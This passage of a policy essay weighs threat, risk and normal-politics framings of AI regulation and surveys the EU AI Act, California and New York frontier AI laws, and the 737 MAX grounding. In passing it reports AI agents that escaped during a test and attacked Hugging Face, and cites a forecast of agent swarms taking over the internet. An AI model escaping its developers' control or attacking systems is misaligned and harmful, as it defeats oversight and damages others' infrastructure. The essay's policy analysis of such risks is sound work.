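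Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain that Corry's approach does not require an existential threat, covers social and economic concerns alongside security, and replaces emergency action with long-term planning. They compare it with the alternatives in a table adapted from work by Mark Rhinard and colleagues (2024) on climate adaptation. The version below adds the example of an AI model that could help hackers attack hospitals.

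| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it says | Something will directly harm what we value | Certain conditions could lead to harm | People can measure, adjust and govern the issue |
| What it asks for | Defence against an outside danger | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What it permits | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Compromises between competing goods |
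| The hospital case | "Enemy hackers will use this model, so seize it now" | "Test models before release, and help hospitals to prepare" | "How much should we pay for safer models?" |

A regulator could use the risk and normal-politics approaches at the same time. The main difference is that a risk framing builds in a safety margin before bargaining starts, whereas in normal politics safety competes with price and convenience from the beginning.

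Risk framing has its own drawbacks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that it can spread a vague, permanent sense of insecurity through public and private life and encourage people to monitor their own behavior. A war eventually ends, but the risk of a cyberattack never falls to zero, so precautions against it may never end.

They nevertheless conclude that managing risks leads to more lasting and cooperative policies than identifying threats. In the long run, they would like AI to move from risk framing into normal politics. Their reasoning is plausible, because two rivals can adopt the same safety test without accusing each other, and neither has to keep its public frightened for the test to continue.

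Their evidence cannot support that conclusion, though. They counted and interpreted language in 25 texts, but governments sustain cooperation over many years, and they did not track any policy to see whether it survived a change of government or whether a rival joined it. To test the conclusion, researchers would need to compare international problems with similarly expensive remedies, some described by governments as threats and others as risks, and check a decade later which agreements still worked. They would also have to rule out that governments talk calmly about risks because they already trust each other enough to bargain.

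The Montreal Protocol fits the article's conclusion well, but ozone depletion also had a cheap remedy. The article's closing pages are more tentative than its abstract, and the claim there is only that risk management "could" support long-term oversight.

### What ordinary law already does

Existing laws show what normal procedures can achieve without an emergency. The strongest is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which since August 2025 has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models (those that can perform many kinds of task). Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

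The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can now inspect models, block them from the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The White House accord, by contrast, had no fines for companies that ignored it.

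Europe's power to take a model off the market is close to the one Lutnick used against Anthropic in June. But an elected parliament debated the European power for years, the criteria are public, and a company can challenge its use in court. Governments can therefore have severe powers over AI without declaring an emergency, which weakens one argument for securitizing it.

The Act has large gaps. It exempts military and national security uses, and its main duties apply to models that companies put on the European market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped during a test, and a rule that starts at the point of sale can come too late for such cases.

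California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers more of what companies do internally. Large developers must publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and give summaries to the state of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and it explicitly includes incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control. Legislators thus addressed loss of control, one of the main fears about AI, in an ordinary statute that also has rules on paperwork and whistleblowers.

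California's penalties are much weaker than Europe's. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as a large developer.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Ordinary law can also address particular uses of AI. Illinois banned therapy by AI in August 2025, and since January 2026 it has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers. These rules do little to prevent extinction, but they protect people from harms that governments would probably neglect during a national emergency over AI.

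State laws are also vulnerable to federal challenge. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to fight them in court. Neither Europe nor any of the three states has limited how capable a model may become.

### Can ordinary law keep up?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and officials could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. The first draft had no such rules because ChatGPT did not yet exist. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that after passing the Act, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, a legislature that works at this speed will act too late.

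Legislators can reduce the problem by letting regulators update the details. The Commission, for example, can change the training threshold without a new Act. Emergency decisions are faster, but they can disappear quickly, as Lutnick's June order did. The state laws have lasted longer despite Trump's opposition, partly because the US Senate voted almost unanimously against blocking them.

Borders are a more serious obstacle. The EU can set conditions for any company that wants European customers, including American and Chinese ones, but it cannot stop a laboratory in California or Hangzhou from training a dangerous model for its own use. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that risk management will need trust between states, shared standards and rules that keep up with the technology. They also argue for risk management partly on the grounds that it builds this kind of cooperation, so they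 cannot assume that trust exists from the start.

The most difficult limits would be those that made a country give up its lead. Normal politics allows compromises between competing goods, and most governments highly value military power and economic growth. A legislature that accepted a limit on AI training one year could reconsider it at the next budget or election. Someone who calls uncontrolled AI a threat to survival is trying to rule out such compromises. This is the best argument for a security frame, though the frame works only as long as the audience remains convinced.

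Aviation shows how far ordinary regulation can go. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, the second crash of that model within five months. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States, after resisting, did so on 13 March. American regulators used ordinary safety law to keep it grounded for 20 months, at enormous cost to the country's largest aircraft maker, while its European competitor carried on selling. No president had to declare that the nation's survival was at stake. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because 346 people had died by then, the regulators knew where to find every aircraft, and nobody in Washington believed that the United States would lose a war if it stopped flying the 737 MAX.
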